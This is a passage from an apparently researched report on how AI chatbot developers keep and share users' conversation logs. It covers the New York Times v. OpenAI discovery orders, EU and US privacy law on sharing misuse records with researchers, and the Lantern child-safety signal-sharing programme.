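### People who stop asking

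People may also avoid asking certain questions if they expect someone to keep and read them. The best-known evidence concerns government surveillance. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney studied traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles related to terrorism. Views dropped abruptly after June 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks revealed the scale of American internet surveillance.

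This is only indirect evidence about chatbots. A government can imprison people, while a developer can usually only close an account or refer the user to the police. But people tell chatbots things they would never type into an encyclopaedia. Some self-censorship is likely, but Penney's results do not show how much, or whether keeping conversations for two years would cause more of it than keeping them for 30 days.

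### *The New York Times v. OpenAI*

Users can also lose control of their conversations through a lawsuit that has nothing to do with them. In December 2023, *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that the companies had copied millions of its articles to build their AI products. A federal court in Manhattan is handling the case together with similar ones brought by other publishers and groups of authors. OpenAI's main defence is fair use, an American rule that allows some copying without the owner's permission.

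ChatGPT's logs could show how often the chatbot reproduced articles and whether people used it as a substitute for news sites. In January 2025 the publishers complained that OpenAI was deleting this evidence. Ona Wang, the magistrate judge supervising the exchange of evidence, at first refused to make the company keep everything. She asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted to delete. OpenAI opposed having to keep every chat, citing its users' wishes and privacy laws around the world.

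Four months later OpenAI had still not said whether it would keep those chats without an order. Wang's *Order* (2025) of 13 May directed it to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even if a user had asked for the data to be deleted or a privacy law might require it.

OpenAI normally erases deleted chats within 30 days. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the court order to preserve them covered its Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and most API customers, but not its Enterprise and Edu plans. Customers with zero data retention were unaffected because OpenAI had not stored their data. Ordinary consumers had the least protection because they could not negotiate such terms.

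In June, OpenAI (2025) objected that the order was "sweeping, unprecedented" and disregarded its users' privacy choices. District Judge Sidney Stein rejected the objection. He pointed out that the company's user agreement allowed it to keep data for legal proceedings, according to *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court*.

OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025. The following month, OpenAI said it was still holding some data from April to September, which only a small legal and security team could open. It no longer had to keep conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. An American who deleted a chat in May, expecting it to be gone by June, still had no date in October for when it would be erased.

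#### Twenty million conversations

The publishers also wanted to read chats. In May 2025 they proposed a sample of 1.4 billion, later asked for 120 million, and then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. These chats dated from December 2022 to November 2024, before the preservation order, so OpenAI had them mostly because of its ordinary storage practices.

The two sides then disagreed about what the publishers would receive. OpenAI proposed to search the sample for text from the publishers' works and hand over the matches. Classifiers would describe how people had used ChatGPT in the remaining conversations, so nobody would need to read them. According to OpenAI, the publishers and their expert had estimated that 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations were relevant to their works, which is 200 to 1,200 conversations in a sample of 20 million.

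Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million in November 2025, after the company had removed identifying details, and refused in December to reconsider. OpenAI then appealed to Stein with several objections:

- Removing names and contact details leaves private matters in the text, such as medical problems or confidential source code.
- The users had no part in the case and no opportunity to object.
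- A protective order, which restricts what the parties may do with evidence, does not stop them from reading it.
- The *Times* had successfully resisted handing over its own employees' chatbot logs, partly by claiming a journalist's right to protect sources.

A spokesperson for the newspaper told Fox News that "no ChatGPT user's privacy is at risk" because OpenAI itself would anonymise the chats and a protective order would cover them.

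Wang had called the users' privacy interests "sincere" but found the whole sample relevant. OpenAI's fair use defence relied partly on the many uses of ChatGPT besides reading news, so conversations that contained no articles were evidence too. On 5 January 2026 Stein upheld her orders. As National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026) explains, he thought three safeguards were enough: the reduction from tens of billions of chats to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and the protective order. He also distinguished the users, who had voluntarily given their words to OpenAI, from people whose phones the authorities had tapped.

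Stein reviewed Wang's rulings without deciding the question afresh. He found them "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law", according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. That standard gives a magistrate judge considerable freedom. His safeguards make it less likely that someone will identify a user or publish a chat. They give less protection to a person whose private details remain in the text, and the smaller sample doesn't help anyone whose conversation is in it. People who choose to give a secret to a chatbot's developer have hardly agreed to share it with a newspaper's lawyers.

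OpenAI's position was also awkward because it had kept the conversations in the first place. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, University of Vermont lecturer Ryan Kriger said, "If they really cared about privacy, they wouldn't be collecting all this data."

OpenAI delivered the sample in December 2025, while its appeal was pending. The sample had more than 19 billion redactions, or roughly a thousand per conversation. Wang called it "unusable", and the company supplied a less redacted version on 22 January. OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that it provided the data under controls intended to stop the *Times* from copying or printing irrelevant material.

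#### More chats, and a dispute about deletion

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over another 88 million conversations. They dated from before the company introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from repeating protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Whitford and Rubenfeld reported in *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (2026) that the parties would discuss privacy protections at a confidential conference.

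OpenAI had gathered these chats for its own research. In a later court filing, the News Plaintiffs (2026) described two sets, of 78 million and 10 million chats, from an internal project on how often its models repeated copyrighted text. They said OpenAI had assembled the larger set by June 2023. A collection of misuse records that a company builds for threat research could become evidence in the same way, perhaps years later and in an unrelated dispute.

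On 9 July 2026, the publishers asked the court to penalise OpenAI, alleging that it had deleted billions of chats after the *Times* sued and had continued deleting chats after the preservation order. They asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million chats and to tell the jury about the deletions. A lawyer for the *Daily News* accused the company of "hiding and destroying evidence", according to *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (ABC News, 2026). OpenAI replied in August that the publishers had mischaracterised events and were complaining about routine practices, according to *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (Mealey's, 2026).

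In the United States, a company must suspend routine deletion of relevant records once it is sued, so a court may penalize a developer for keeping its promise to delete users' conversations promptly.

Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that in early November 2026 the parties were still waiting for a summary judgment ruling, which would decide the central copyright question of fair use without a trial.

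### What short periods, access logs and appeals can fix

Defenders of record-keeping can argue that these harms come from keeping too much for too long, with too few controls. Short retention periods are the most effective of the usual remedies, since nobody can leak, misread or demand a deleted conversation. The 2025 order did not affect customers with zero data retention because their conversations were not stored.

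But a developer can keep to a short retention period only while it is free to delete chats. The preservation order was in force for 136 days. OpenAI could already have been holding deleted chats for up to 30 days when the order began, so a store covering one month of deleted chats could grow to cover more than five months.

Short retention periods can also make mistakes harder to correct. If a company deletes the novelist's chat but keeps its classifier score, as Anthropic's consumer policy allows, she can no longer use the text to show that she was writing fiction. Deleting the score too would solve this problem, but the company could then no longer recognise some repeat offenders.

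Access logs deter employees from browsing users' data and help investigators find those who do. They might have exposed the Ring employee sooner if someone had checked them. They don't stop an authorised reviewer from reading a user's conversation for a legitimate reason, a thief from stealing it, or a court from ordering its disclosure.

An appeal can reverse a wrongful ban, ideally heard by a second reviewer who sees the full conversation and the user's explanation. The security tester could produce her contract, but someone who wrote to a chatbot in despair may have no document to show and not want to discuss the conversation with a stranger. If 50 of the 100 wrongly flagged people in the example were banned and appealed, and the company corrected 80% of those cases, it would restore 40 accounts. The other 50 people might never learn that they had been flagged, so they would not know to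 challenge it.

If the company had shared its suspicions, it would also have to send a correction to every recipient, and each recipient would have to act on it. The San Francisco father could not get his account back even from the company that made the original mistake, after the police had cleared him.

None of these measures restores privacy once a stranger has read an intimate conversation. They may reduce self-censorship if users know about them and trust them, but a developer would have trouble telling whether they did, because its logs contain only the questions people were willing to ask.

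## What does privacy law allow developers to keep and share?

European and American privacy law both let AI developers keep records of misuse for security. Sharing those records with outside researchers is harder, and a request may meet one legal system's requirements but not the other's.

Suppose a German state university wants to study how fraudsters use chatbots. It asks an American developer for all the prompts from European users that were flagged in the past two years, with account details. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to the developer because it offers its chatbot to people in Europe. The GDPR places most duties on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. The developer is the controller for its consumer chats, and the university would be the controller for its study.

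A business customer is normally the controller of the data in its chats, and the developer only handles that data on the customer's behalf, so the university would have to ask the customer. An old, undated version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* stated this division explicitly.

As written, the request would probably fail. The table lists the main obstacles and what might overcome them.

| GDPR rule | Obstacle | Possible remedy |
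|---|---|---|
| Purpose limitation (Article 5) | Minor, if the study is real research | A research plan and ethical review |
| Minimisation (Article 5) | The university wants every flagged prompt, with account details | Confirmed payment fraud only, with codes instead of names |
| Storage limitation (Article 5) | The developer may already have deleted the text | An agreed project before the text expires |
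| Legal basis (Article 6) | Users do not expect a university to read their chats | Strong safeguards, and a public research task for the university |
| Sensitive data (Article 9) | Chats mention health, sex life, religion or politics | Filtering, and a national research law |
| Criminal offences (Article 10) | The records accuse people of fraud | Legal authorisation, or data that identify nobody |
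| Erasure (Article 17) | Some users will ask for deletion | Removing them from a large sample |
| Transfers abroad | Minor for data going to Germany | Keeping the research team in Europe |

A developer could also refuse to share data with researchers. The GDPR permits some sharing for research but gives researchers no right to demand data. The Digital Services Act, by contrast, gives vetted researchers access to data from some large platforms.

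### Does the fraud study count as research?

The developer collected the prompts to answer them and to police its service, so a university study is a new purpose. The GDPR normally requires a developer to show that a new purpose is compatible with the original one, but it presumes that scientific research is compatible.

In April 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, published a draft interpretation of these rules, *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes*. Under the draft, neither the company that shares data nor the researcher who receives it has to run the compatibility test, but the project must be genuine research. The EDPB looks for a methodical approach, ethical standards, verifiable results, independent and qualified researchers, an aim of adding to public knowledge, and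 the potential to do so. A university fraud study with a research plan and ethical approval should meet all six.

A developer's own threat research is harder to classify. Its analysts may be methodical and publish their findings, but their employer chooses the cases and outsiders usually can't check the data. In one EDPB example, an AI start-up studies bias in generative models with a university, submits to ethical review and publishes a peer-reviewed paper. The project counts as research even though the company may profit from it. A retailer that analyses its customers for marketing does not qualify. In-house threat research falls between the two, and a company that met only some of the criteria would have to justify calling its work research.

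The criteria may change. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to put a definition of scientific research into the GDPR for the first time, as Wyber (2026) explains in *What Counts as Scientific Research?*

### Two readings of data minimisation

Article 5 also requires data minimisation and limits storage to the time needed for its purpose. Critics and defenders of misuse logs interpret these limits differently.

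On the strict reading, a company may not keep data just because they might be useful later. The draft guidelines support this reading for research. The EDPB accepts that a company may store data for future studies after the original purpose has ended, but not for "generic scientific research purposes". The company must at least specify an area of research, explain how it expects to use the data, select the categories of data it needs and regularly review whether it still needs them.

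The EU Court of Justice has also ruled against companies that kept data too long. Digi, a Hungarian internet provider, copied customer data into a test database to fix a fault and left the copy there. An ethical hacker broke into the database about a year and a half later. In 2022 the Court accepted the copying but held that Digi could not keep the copy longer than it needed to run the tests and correct the errors. In 2023 the Court ruled that SCHUFA, a German credit agency, could not keep records of people's release from debt for three years when the public register deleted them after six months. SCHUFA had argued that the records helped predict whether people would pay their debts.

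Under the security reading, detecting abuse is a separate purpose, and a developer may keep the records for as long as it needs them for that purpose. The GDPR's preamble recognises fraud prevention and network security as legitimate interests. Anthropic's old policy also listed detecting misuse and fraud among the company's legitimate interests. Defenders of this reading can also cite attacks that are visible only across many requests.

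The security reading is right that a developer doesn't need to know in advance which prompts will matter, just as a bank records every customer without knowing which footage it will need. But a security purpose justifies a particular retention period only if the developer can explain why it needs that long. Anthropic explained its 30-day rule by describing attackers who send hundreds of variations of a prompt. Its case for keeping flagged text for two years is weaker, because the campaigns in published reports were mostly fast. Keeping classifier scores for seven years is even harder to justify, because the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and the scores can't be checked against the original text once it is deleted.

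Regulators have given little direct guidance on this dispute. Much of their guidance for AI developers concerns training data. In July 2026, the EDPB adopted guidelines on web scraping for generative AI, according to *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping for generative AI* (2026), a notice from Malta's regulator, the IDPC. Enforcement has also focused on other problems. In 2025, Italy's regulator fined Luka, which makes the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million, partly because Luka had not properly identified a legal basis for using people's data. The decision shows that regulators will examine how chatbot companies justify collecting data, but it did not concern misuse logs.

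Under either reading, the university has asked for too much. In the earlier invented example, limiting the request to flags that a human reviewer upheld would cut the innocent conversations from about 5,000 to about 100. The university would lose the cases needed to study the classifier's mistakes, but that is not the purpose of this study. The university also has little need for names or payment details. The EDPB expects researchers to use anonymous data where they can, pseudonymised data otherwise, and directly identifying data only when strictly necessary.

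The developer may have deleted some of the older text by the time the university asks. If they agree on a payment fraud study before the rest is due to be deleted, the developer can argue for keeping the relevant chats until the study ends. Its argument would be much weaker if it had kept everything in case a university asked.

### Legal basis and the balancing test

The presumption about research covers only whether the new purpose is compatible with the old one. The developer and the university each still need a legal basis under Article 6.

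The developer would probably rely on legitimate interests under Article 6(1)(f) of the GDPR. It would have to identify a legitimate interest, show that sharing the data is necessary for it, and weigh that interest against the users' interests and rights. The EDPB says controllers can often give research significant weight in this balance, whether or not anyone profits from it.

Users' reasonable expectations weigh against sharing. A person who asks a chatbot how to answer a threatening debt collector is unlikely to expect a professor to read the exchange, especially if the developer flagged it by mistake. Safeguards can reduce the harm to users, but the EDPB indicated in a 2024 opinion on AI models that measures the GDPR already requires do not count as extra mitigation. The developer would have to go further, for example by letting researchers read the chats only on a secure system that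 blocks downloads.

The original request would probably fail this test because it combines names, intimate text and thousands of innocent people. A request for coded, confirmed fraud cases on a secure system would have a good chance of passing. Much would depend on whether the developer had told users that researchers might see flagged chats.

A public authority cannot rely on legitimate interests when it performs its official tasks, so a German state university would need a different legal basis. It could use Article 6(1)(e), which covers tasks in the public interest, if a law gives it the task of conducting research, as German states' higher-education laws generally do.

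Consent is a poor alternative for both. Few fraudsters would agree, and those who did would be an unrepresentative sample. The developer also could not require users to consent to research before using the chatbot, because the research is not needed to provide it.

### Sensitive data and accusations of crime

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the use of data about health, sex life, religion, political opinions and some other subjects unless an exception applies, and a legitimate interest is not one of the exceptions. The prohibition extends to information that someone could infer, so it may cover a prompt about a particular medicine if the prompt reveals an illness. In a 2023 case involving Meta, the EU Court of Justice held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, a single sensitive item can bring the whole set under the prohibition.

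The exception for information that people have "manifestly" made public doesn't cover private chats, and explicit consent has the problems already described. The best remaining option is a national law that permits research with sensitive data. One example the EDPB lists is section 27 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act, which lets researchers use sensitive data without consent if they need the data and their interest substantially outweighs the person's. State universities usually follow similar provisions in their own state's law.

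However, the university's exception does not automatically cover the developer. Each controller needs its own exception, and an American company or its Irish subsidiary may not be able to rely on a law written for a German state's universities. Removing chats that mention health or politics would reduce the problem for both the university and the developer, though a filter would miss some of those chats.

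Article 10 may be harder to satisfy. It allows the use of data about criminal convictions and offences only under the control of an official authority or where EU or national law authorises it. Whether a fraud flag counts as data about an offence is debatable. A developer could argue that the flag records a breach of its own usage policy, and that no court has examined the breach. But a reviewer's note such as "phishing page, stolen bank codes" plainly describes a crime. The EU Court of Justice has also interpreted the article broadly. In 2021 it ruled that Article 10 covered even penalty points for traffic offences, although those were official records and not a company's suspicions.

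If regulators took the broad view, developers could have trouble keeping misuse logs as well as sharing them. Section 27 would not help, because it is an exception to Article 9, not Article 10. The university would need another legal authorisation, or data that do not identify the suspected fraudsters by name or otherwise.

### Notice, erasure and safeguards

The developer would have to tell users before reusing their chats for research, early enough for them to object. The easiest way would be to list university researchers in its privacy notice when it first collects the chats. The EDPB says a company normally doesn't need to give a new notice when it adds a partner from a category it has already disclosed. For older chats collected without such a notice, the developer would probably have to contact the users, including people it has banned.

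This duty conflicts with the usual privacy advice to remove identities early. The EDPB warns companies not to knowingly delete contact details if they expect to use the data for research later, because they would then be unable to tell people about it. A developer planning such a study might therefore have to keep email addresses it would otherwise erase. It could store the addresses separately and give the university only the chats.

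Some users will ask the developer to erase their chats. Article 17 lets a controller refuse if erasure would probably make the research impossible or seriously impair it. The EDPB interprets this narrowly. Losing one chat from a study of 20,000 fraud chats would hardly matter, so the developer and the university should delete it, but losing one operator from a study that follows 12 over two years could ruin the analysis. The developer must consider each request individually. If it deletes anything, it must tell the university, unless doing so would be impossible or disproportionately difficult.

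A fraudster might use the same right to remove evidence. The developer could refuse if it still needed the record to detect abuse or defend itself against a legal claim. That justifies keeping the record in the security log, but not necessarily in the university's copy.

Article 89 makes all these research provisions conditional on appropriate safeguards. In one of the EDPB's examples, a public agency holds pseudonymised school records. Researchers submit a detailed plan, sign confidentiality agreements and work remotely in a secure environment. They can download only aggregated results, and they need ethical approval to see notes on pupils' health. A developer could copy most of this arrangement for chats involving fraud.

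The university would still have its duties even if it never held the chats. In another example, a university hires a retail analytics company to study loyalty card data on its behalf. That university is still the controller because it decided the study's purpose and methods.

### Sending data across borders

The GDPR restricts sending personal data out of the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), but has no equivalent restriction on data coming in. If the developer's European subsidiary first sent the chats to the United States, it needed a legal mechanism such as the EU–US Data Privacy Framework, which the EU's General Court upheld in September 2025, or standard contractual clauses approved by the Commission. Sending the chats on to Germany needs no further transfer permission.

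The rules would cause more difficulty if the German researchers invited a colleague in Boston to join them. EU regulators treat remote access from outside the European Economic Area as a data transfer, even if the files stay on a server in Germany. In June 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner concluded that the chatbot company DeepSeek had unlawfully transferred users' data to China, and reported its app to Apple and Google as illegal content.

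### When a code is enough: *EDPS v SRB*

The developer could replace every name in the chats with a code and keep the key. In a case about a failed bank, the EU Court of Justice addressed whether a recipient like the university could treat such data as anonymous.

After handling the collapse of Banco Popular Español in 2017, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, invited the bank's former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It passed some comments to the accounting firm Deloitte with codes in place of names. Several commenters complained that the SRB had not told them Deloitte would receive their data. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, agreed with them. The General Court annulled the EDPS's decision in 2023, but the Court of Justice overturned that judgment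 on 4 September 2025 and sent the case back to the General Court.

The press release on the ruling, the Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), sets out three findings:

- A personal opinion necessarily relates to the person who expressed it.
- Pseudonymised data are not personal data for everyone in every case. If the recipient has no realistic way of identifying the person, the data may not be personal for that recipient.
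- The sender must judge its duty to inform people from its own position when it collects the data. The SRB could identify the commenters, so it had to tell them about Deloitte, whatever Deloitte could do with the comments.

The ruling applied a separate regulation for EU institutions, but that regulation defines personal data as the GDPR does. The EDPB adopted the ruling's approach in draft guidelines on anonymisation in July 2026. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) notes that the same dataset can be personal data for one party and anonymous for another.

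This could remove most of the GDPR's obstacles for the university. If it could not realistically identify anyone in the coded chats, it would not be handling personal data, and Articles 9 and 10 would not apply to its study. The developer would gain much less because it holds the key. For the developer, the chats remain personal data, so it still needs a legal basis for sharing them and must inform its users. Anthropic's old policy described a similar arrangement inside the company. Anthropic separated flagged content from the user's ID before training its safety models on it, but reserved the right to reconnect the two to enforce its rules. The content was therefore pseudonymised for Anthropic, even if it might have looked anonymous to someone else.

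This solution also works poorly for fraud chats because they often contain other people's details. A fraudster might paste in a list of targets or name the bank manager he is impersonating. Even if a code replaced his account name, the university could identify these people from the text, so the chats would be personal data for the university. A public comment about bank compensation may contain fewer such details than a prompt for a targeted scam.

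A promise not to identify anyone might help, but is probably not enough by itself. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) reproduces the Commission's restatement of the Court's test, under which the risk of identification is insignificant if the law prohibits identification or if it would take disproportionate time, cost and labour. A contract is not a legal prohibition of the same kind. Participants at an EDPB event considered contractual promises useful but possibly insufficient when the parties have different technical abilities, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes report on stakeholder event on anonymisation and pseudonymisation*.

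### The proposed change to "personal data"

In November 2025, the Commission proposed writing its own interpretation of the ruling into the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. Under the proposal, information would not be personal data for one organisation just because another could identify the person.

The EDPB and the EDPS objected that the change would narrow the law and add to legal uncertainty. They wrote that a definition "should say what personal data is, instead of what it is not" (IAPP, *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal*). They also opposed letting the Commission decide by secondary legislation when pseudonymised data stop being personal. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, rejected the Commission's wording in a document dated 20 February 2026 (Stalla-Bourdillon, 2026, *Cracking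 the Anonymisation Test*).

The governments then looked for a narrower change. *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise* (Tar, 2026) reported that a draft of 3 September would keep the general definition but state that pseudonymised data are not personal for an organisation that cannot identify the individual. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). It keeps the existing definition and adds an amendment on standards for pseudonymisation, according to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

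When the Council announced its position, the European Parliament had not yet agreed on its own. The privacy group noyb analysed more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and electronic privacy for its *Ranking* of the members who proposed them. Negotiations can begin only once the Parliament decides, so the university and the developer still have to work with the existing definition and the Court's ruling. The September wording would give the university more certainty about coded chats, but the developer would still hold the key and have the duties that come with it.

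### American law: the text and the account

The developer also has to comply with the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986. Its relevant part, the Stored Communications Act, limits what communications providers may disclose and can protect foreigners too. In 2011 a federal appeals court applied it to an Indian citizen's emails on Microsoft's American servers, so it could also cover European users' prompts.

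The U.S. Code's *§ 2702* bars a provider that serves the public from knowingly disclosing the contents of a communication "to any person or entity" unless an exception applies. The rules are looser for sharing customer records, such as a name or email address, with private recipients.

| Recipient | Prompts and replies | Account records |
|---|---|---|
| Private researcher or company | Only under an exception, such as consent or protecting the provider | Allowed |
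| American government agency | Only under an exception, which may also be an emergency | Only under an exception |

Under the Act, an American developer may give a private researcher the fraudster's name but not what he typed, whereas the EDPB's guidance favours sharing what he typed without his name. Replacing the name with a code would not obviously satisfy the Act, which protects the contents whether or not they identify the author. Aggregated statistics, such as the share of fraud chats that mention banks, are safer to share under both the Act and the European rules.

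The laws differ in the same way when companies share signals with each other. Under the American Act, a developer could send a competitor a fraudster's email address, but it would need an exception to send his prompts. Under the GDPR, the competitor would not be doing scientific research, so the presumption of compatibility would not apply. The sender would have to run the compatibility test and weigh the risk that it had suspected the wrong person.

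#### Are chatbots covered?

Congress wrote the Act for services that transmit messages and services that store or process data for customers, without conversations with software in mind. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, argues that the Act covers chatbots anyway. For more than 20 years, courts have treated exchanges between a person's browser and a website as electronic communications, although no human reads the message at the other end. They have also treated search queries as the contents of communications, and by the same reasoning, prompts and replies are contents too.

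Pfefferkorn also points out that a federal agent cited the Act when applying for a warrant for ChatGPT data. She acknowledges that this is weak evidence, since the agent may have copied the language from a standard form. Lawyers on a panel described in Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* agreed that the Act probably covers many chatbots.

The strongest counterargument is that the Act, as worded, protects data that a company stores or processes for a customer only if the company lacks permission to access the contents for other purposes. A developer allowed to train models on its users' chats arguably has that permission. In 2024 a California appeals court accepted a similar argument about Snap and Meta, and the state's Supreme Court agreed to review the decision. If courts accepted the argument for chatbots, the Act would restrict disclosure much less, and users who allowed training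 on their chats might lose protection without realising it. A cautious developer would still assume that the Act applies.

#### Consent, self-protection and emergencies

Three exceptions matter most for misuse logs. One is that a provider may disclose contents if the user consents. *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025) notes that technology companies usually try to obtain consent through their privacy policies, and that people often question whether this is legally sufficient. Anthropic's old policy allowed disclosure to business partners for purposes that included research. An American court might accept a clause like that as consent, but it would be too broad for the GDPR, which requires consent to be specific and freely given.

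A provider may also disclose contents when necessary to protect its own rights or property. If a fraudster were attacking a developer's systems, the developer could send the fraudster's prompts to a security firm it had hired. A general study of fraud against banks fits this exception poorly, because the exception protects the provider, not the public.

A provider may give contents to a government agency in an emergency involving a danger of death or serious physical injury. Fraud rarely creates such a danger, and even when it does, this exception does not allow the provider to share the data with a university.

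#### Why governments and researchers face different rules

Congress was particularly concerned about government access to private messages, because a government can search a home or bring charges. The Act therefore adds to the Fourth Amendment's protections and usually requires investigators to get a warrant for the contents of messages. It also stops companies from voluntarily giving account records to the government, since agencies could otherwise avoid the legal process. A private researcher cannot prosecute anyone, and Congress left companies free to give account records to private parties. Many companies already traded these records commercially.

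The rules for contents are almost the reverse. Police can obtain a warrant, and the Act also has exceptions for emergencies and for evidence of crime that a provider comes across inadvertently. Researchers cannot obtain a warrant, and the Act has no exception for research. A detective can therefore read a fraudster's chats in a case where a criminologist cannot, even if the criminologist wants only coded text and would never learn the fraudster's name.

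The type of university also matters. The Act defines "governmental entity" as an American federal or state body, so the German university would count as a private recipient. A state university in Michigan might count as part of the state. If so, the developer could not freely share even account records with it.

The developer's best way around the ban on sharing contents might be to hire the German researchers to investigate fraud on its own service. It could then argue that it needed to show them the chats to protect itself. But if it chose their questions or could block their findings, the project would lose the independence that the EDPB expects of scientific research. The contract would have to limit the work to fraud on the developer's service while leaving the methods and publication to the university. Even then, the developer would be relying on untested arguments in both legal systems.

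## What has child-safety signal sharing achieved?

Technology companies already share records of child sexual exploitation, mostly hashes and web addresses rather than conversations. These exchanges have contributed to arrests and to the closure of many thousands of accounts. But outside researchers have no access to Lantern, the programme through which companies share the widest range of these signals, so nobody independent can check how often its signals are wrong.

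### Matching a picture without sending it

Hashes let companies tell that they hold the same picture without sending it to each other. A company that finds a picture of abuse adds the picture's hash to a shared list, and other companies compare the hashes of their users' uploads with the list.

An exact hash, such as MD5, depends on every bit of the file. If someone saves a picture again at slightly lower quality, the new file has a completely different hash and the match fails.

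A perceptual hash depends on what the picture looks like. PDQ, a method developed at Meta, shrinks the picture to a small grey square and describes its broad pattern of light and dark with 256 numbers. It then makes the hash by replacing each number with a 1 if it is above the median and a 0 if not. To compare two pictures, a program counts the positions at which their hashes differ. Two unrelated pictures differ in about 128 of the 256 positions, as expected by chance, while a compressed copy might differ from the original in only ten.

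The company has to decide how many differences to accept. A limit of 30 would catch the compressed copy and almost never match an unrelated picture by chance. A limit of 90 would also catch copies that had been altered more heavily. But if the bits behaved like coin tosses, an unrelated picture would match about 15 entries on a list of 12 million, so the matches would be useless unless someone looked at them.

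Hashing suits child abuse imagery because the same files circulate for years. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit, runs the CyberTipline, the American reporting system for online child exploitation. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, companies submitted 29.4 million images that year, but only 13.9 million were unique. One child's images have appeared in submissions more than 1.4 million times. NCMEC's analysts review a file at least three times before they add its hash to the list they share with companies. By the end of 2025 they had shared more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies.

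Prompts are much harder to match. If a fraudster can replace each of ten words in a prompt with either of two synonyms, the request has 59,049 versions, each with a different exact hash. Software can compare meanings instead of words, but it might then match a novelist's question about poison with a poisoner's. Unlike abuse imagery, which is illegal whoever uploads it, the same prompt can be innocent or criminal depending on who sends it and why. Hash matching also misses a new AI-generated picture until someone has found it and added its hash.

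### What companies put into Lantern

The Tech Coalition, an alliance of technology companies, launched Lantern in 2023 after a two-year pilot. Lantern runs on ThreatExchange, an information-sharing platform that Meta built and hosts. By the end of 2025 it had 31 participants, including three financial institutions, according to the Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025*. Only 15 participants contributed signals that year.

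| Signals shared in 2025 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Web addresses | 574,702 | 58% |
| Hashes | 369,230 | 38% |
| Keywords and AI prompts | 32,729 | 3% |
| Account information | 6,941 | 0.7% |
| Total | 983,602 | 100% |

The report counts keywords and prompts together, so the number of prompts is unknown. Many of the hashes may also be easy to evade. About two-thirds of the new hashes in 2024 were exact hashes of videos, according to figures in the Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024*. An offender can evade these by saving the video again.

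A company may share a signal through Lantern only if the law, Lantern's legal agreement and the company's own published terms permit it. The signal must relate to a breach of the company's rules against child sexual exploitation, and sharing it must be necessary and proportionate. The company must also review the signal manually and attach at least one label from a common list before sharing it. If the suspected offender is a child, the company must take extra care to verify the reason for sharing and send the signal only to the company directly concerned.

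Lantern does not support automatic enforcement. A company that receives a username is supposed to investigate the matching account and act only if it finds a breach of its own rules. This should stop one company's mistake from getting a user banned everywhere, but only if each recipient investigates properly.

Manual review is also less thorough for some signals than for others. Most of the web addresses uploaded in 2024 had only a general label for abuse material. The Tech Coalition suggested that companies may have found the addresses in advertisements or discussions and shared them without opening them. Companies have good reasons not to open such pages, but recipients may then be relying on an unchecked suspicion.

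### Eighteen Cash App accounts

In one case from the 2025 report, police asked Meta for information about a man suspected of producing and distributing abuse material. Meta's investigators found attempts to arrange meetings with children in exchange for money, goods or services. A mother and a babysitter with direct access to children appeared to be involved.

Meta reported the case to NCMEC and shared signals through Lantern. Block, which runs the payment service Cash App, used the signals to find 18 accounts linked to suspected sales or purchases of abuse material. It closed the accounts and reported them to the authorities. Microsoft took action against several Xbox accounts. The police later confirmed that Meta's information had contributed to an investigation that led to several arrests.

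Block already had the payment records, but a small transfer between two adults looks ordinary. To recognize the abuse, Block needed only a few identifiers and some context from Meta, which had the conversations that explained the transfers. The case is good evidence that shared signals can reveal abuse that one company would have missed. However, the Tech Coalition chose the case, and successful cases cannot show how often other signals produce no useful result.

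### Three times the signals, a third of the accounts

When it published the report in April 2026, the Tech Coalition announced more than 350,000 enforcement actions since the pilot (*Tech industry more than doubles child safety improvements in 2025*, 2026). That total combines accounts, web addresses and pieces of content. About 77,000 of the actions took place in 2025, compared with about 244,000 in 2024. The Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2023* contains the earliest figures.

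| | Up to end of 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signals added | 768,044 | 296,336 | 983,602 |
| Of these, account information | 154,748 | 52,761 | 6,941 |
| Accounts acted on | 30,989 | 102,082 | 31,504 |
| Web addresses acted on | 389 | 135,077 | 27,646 |
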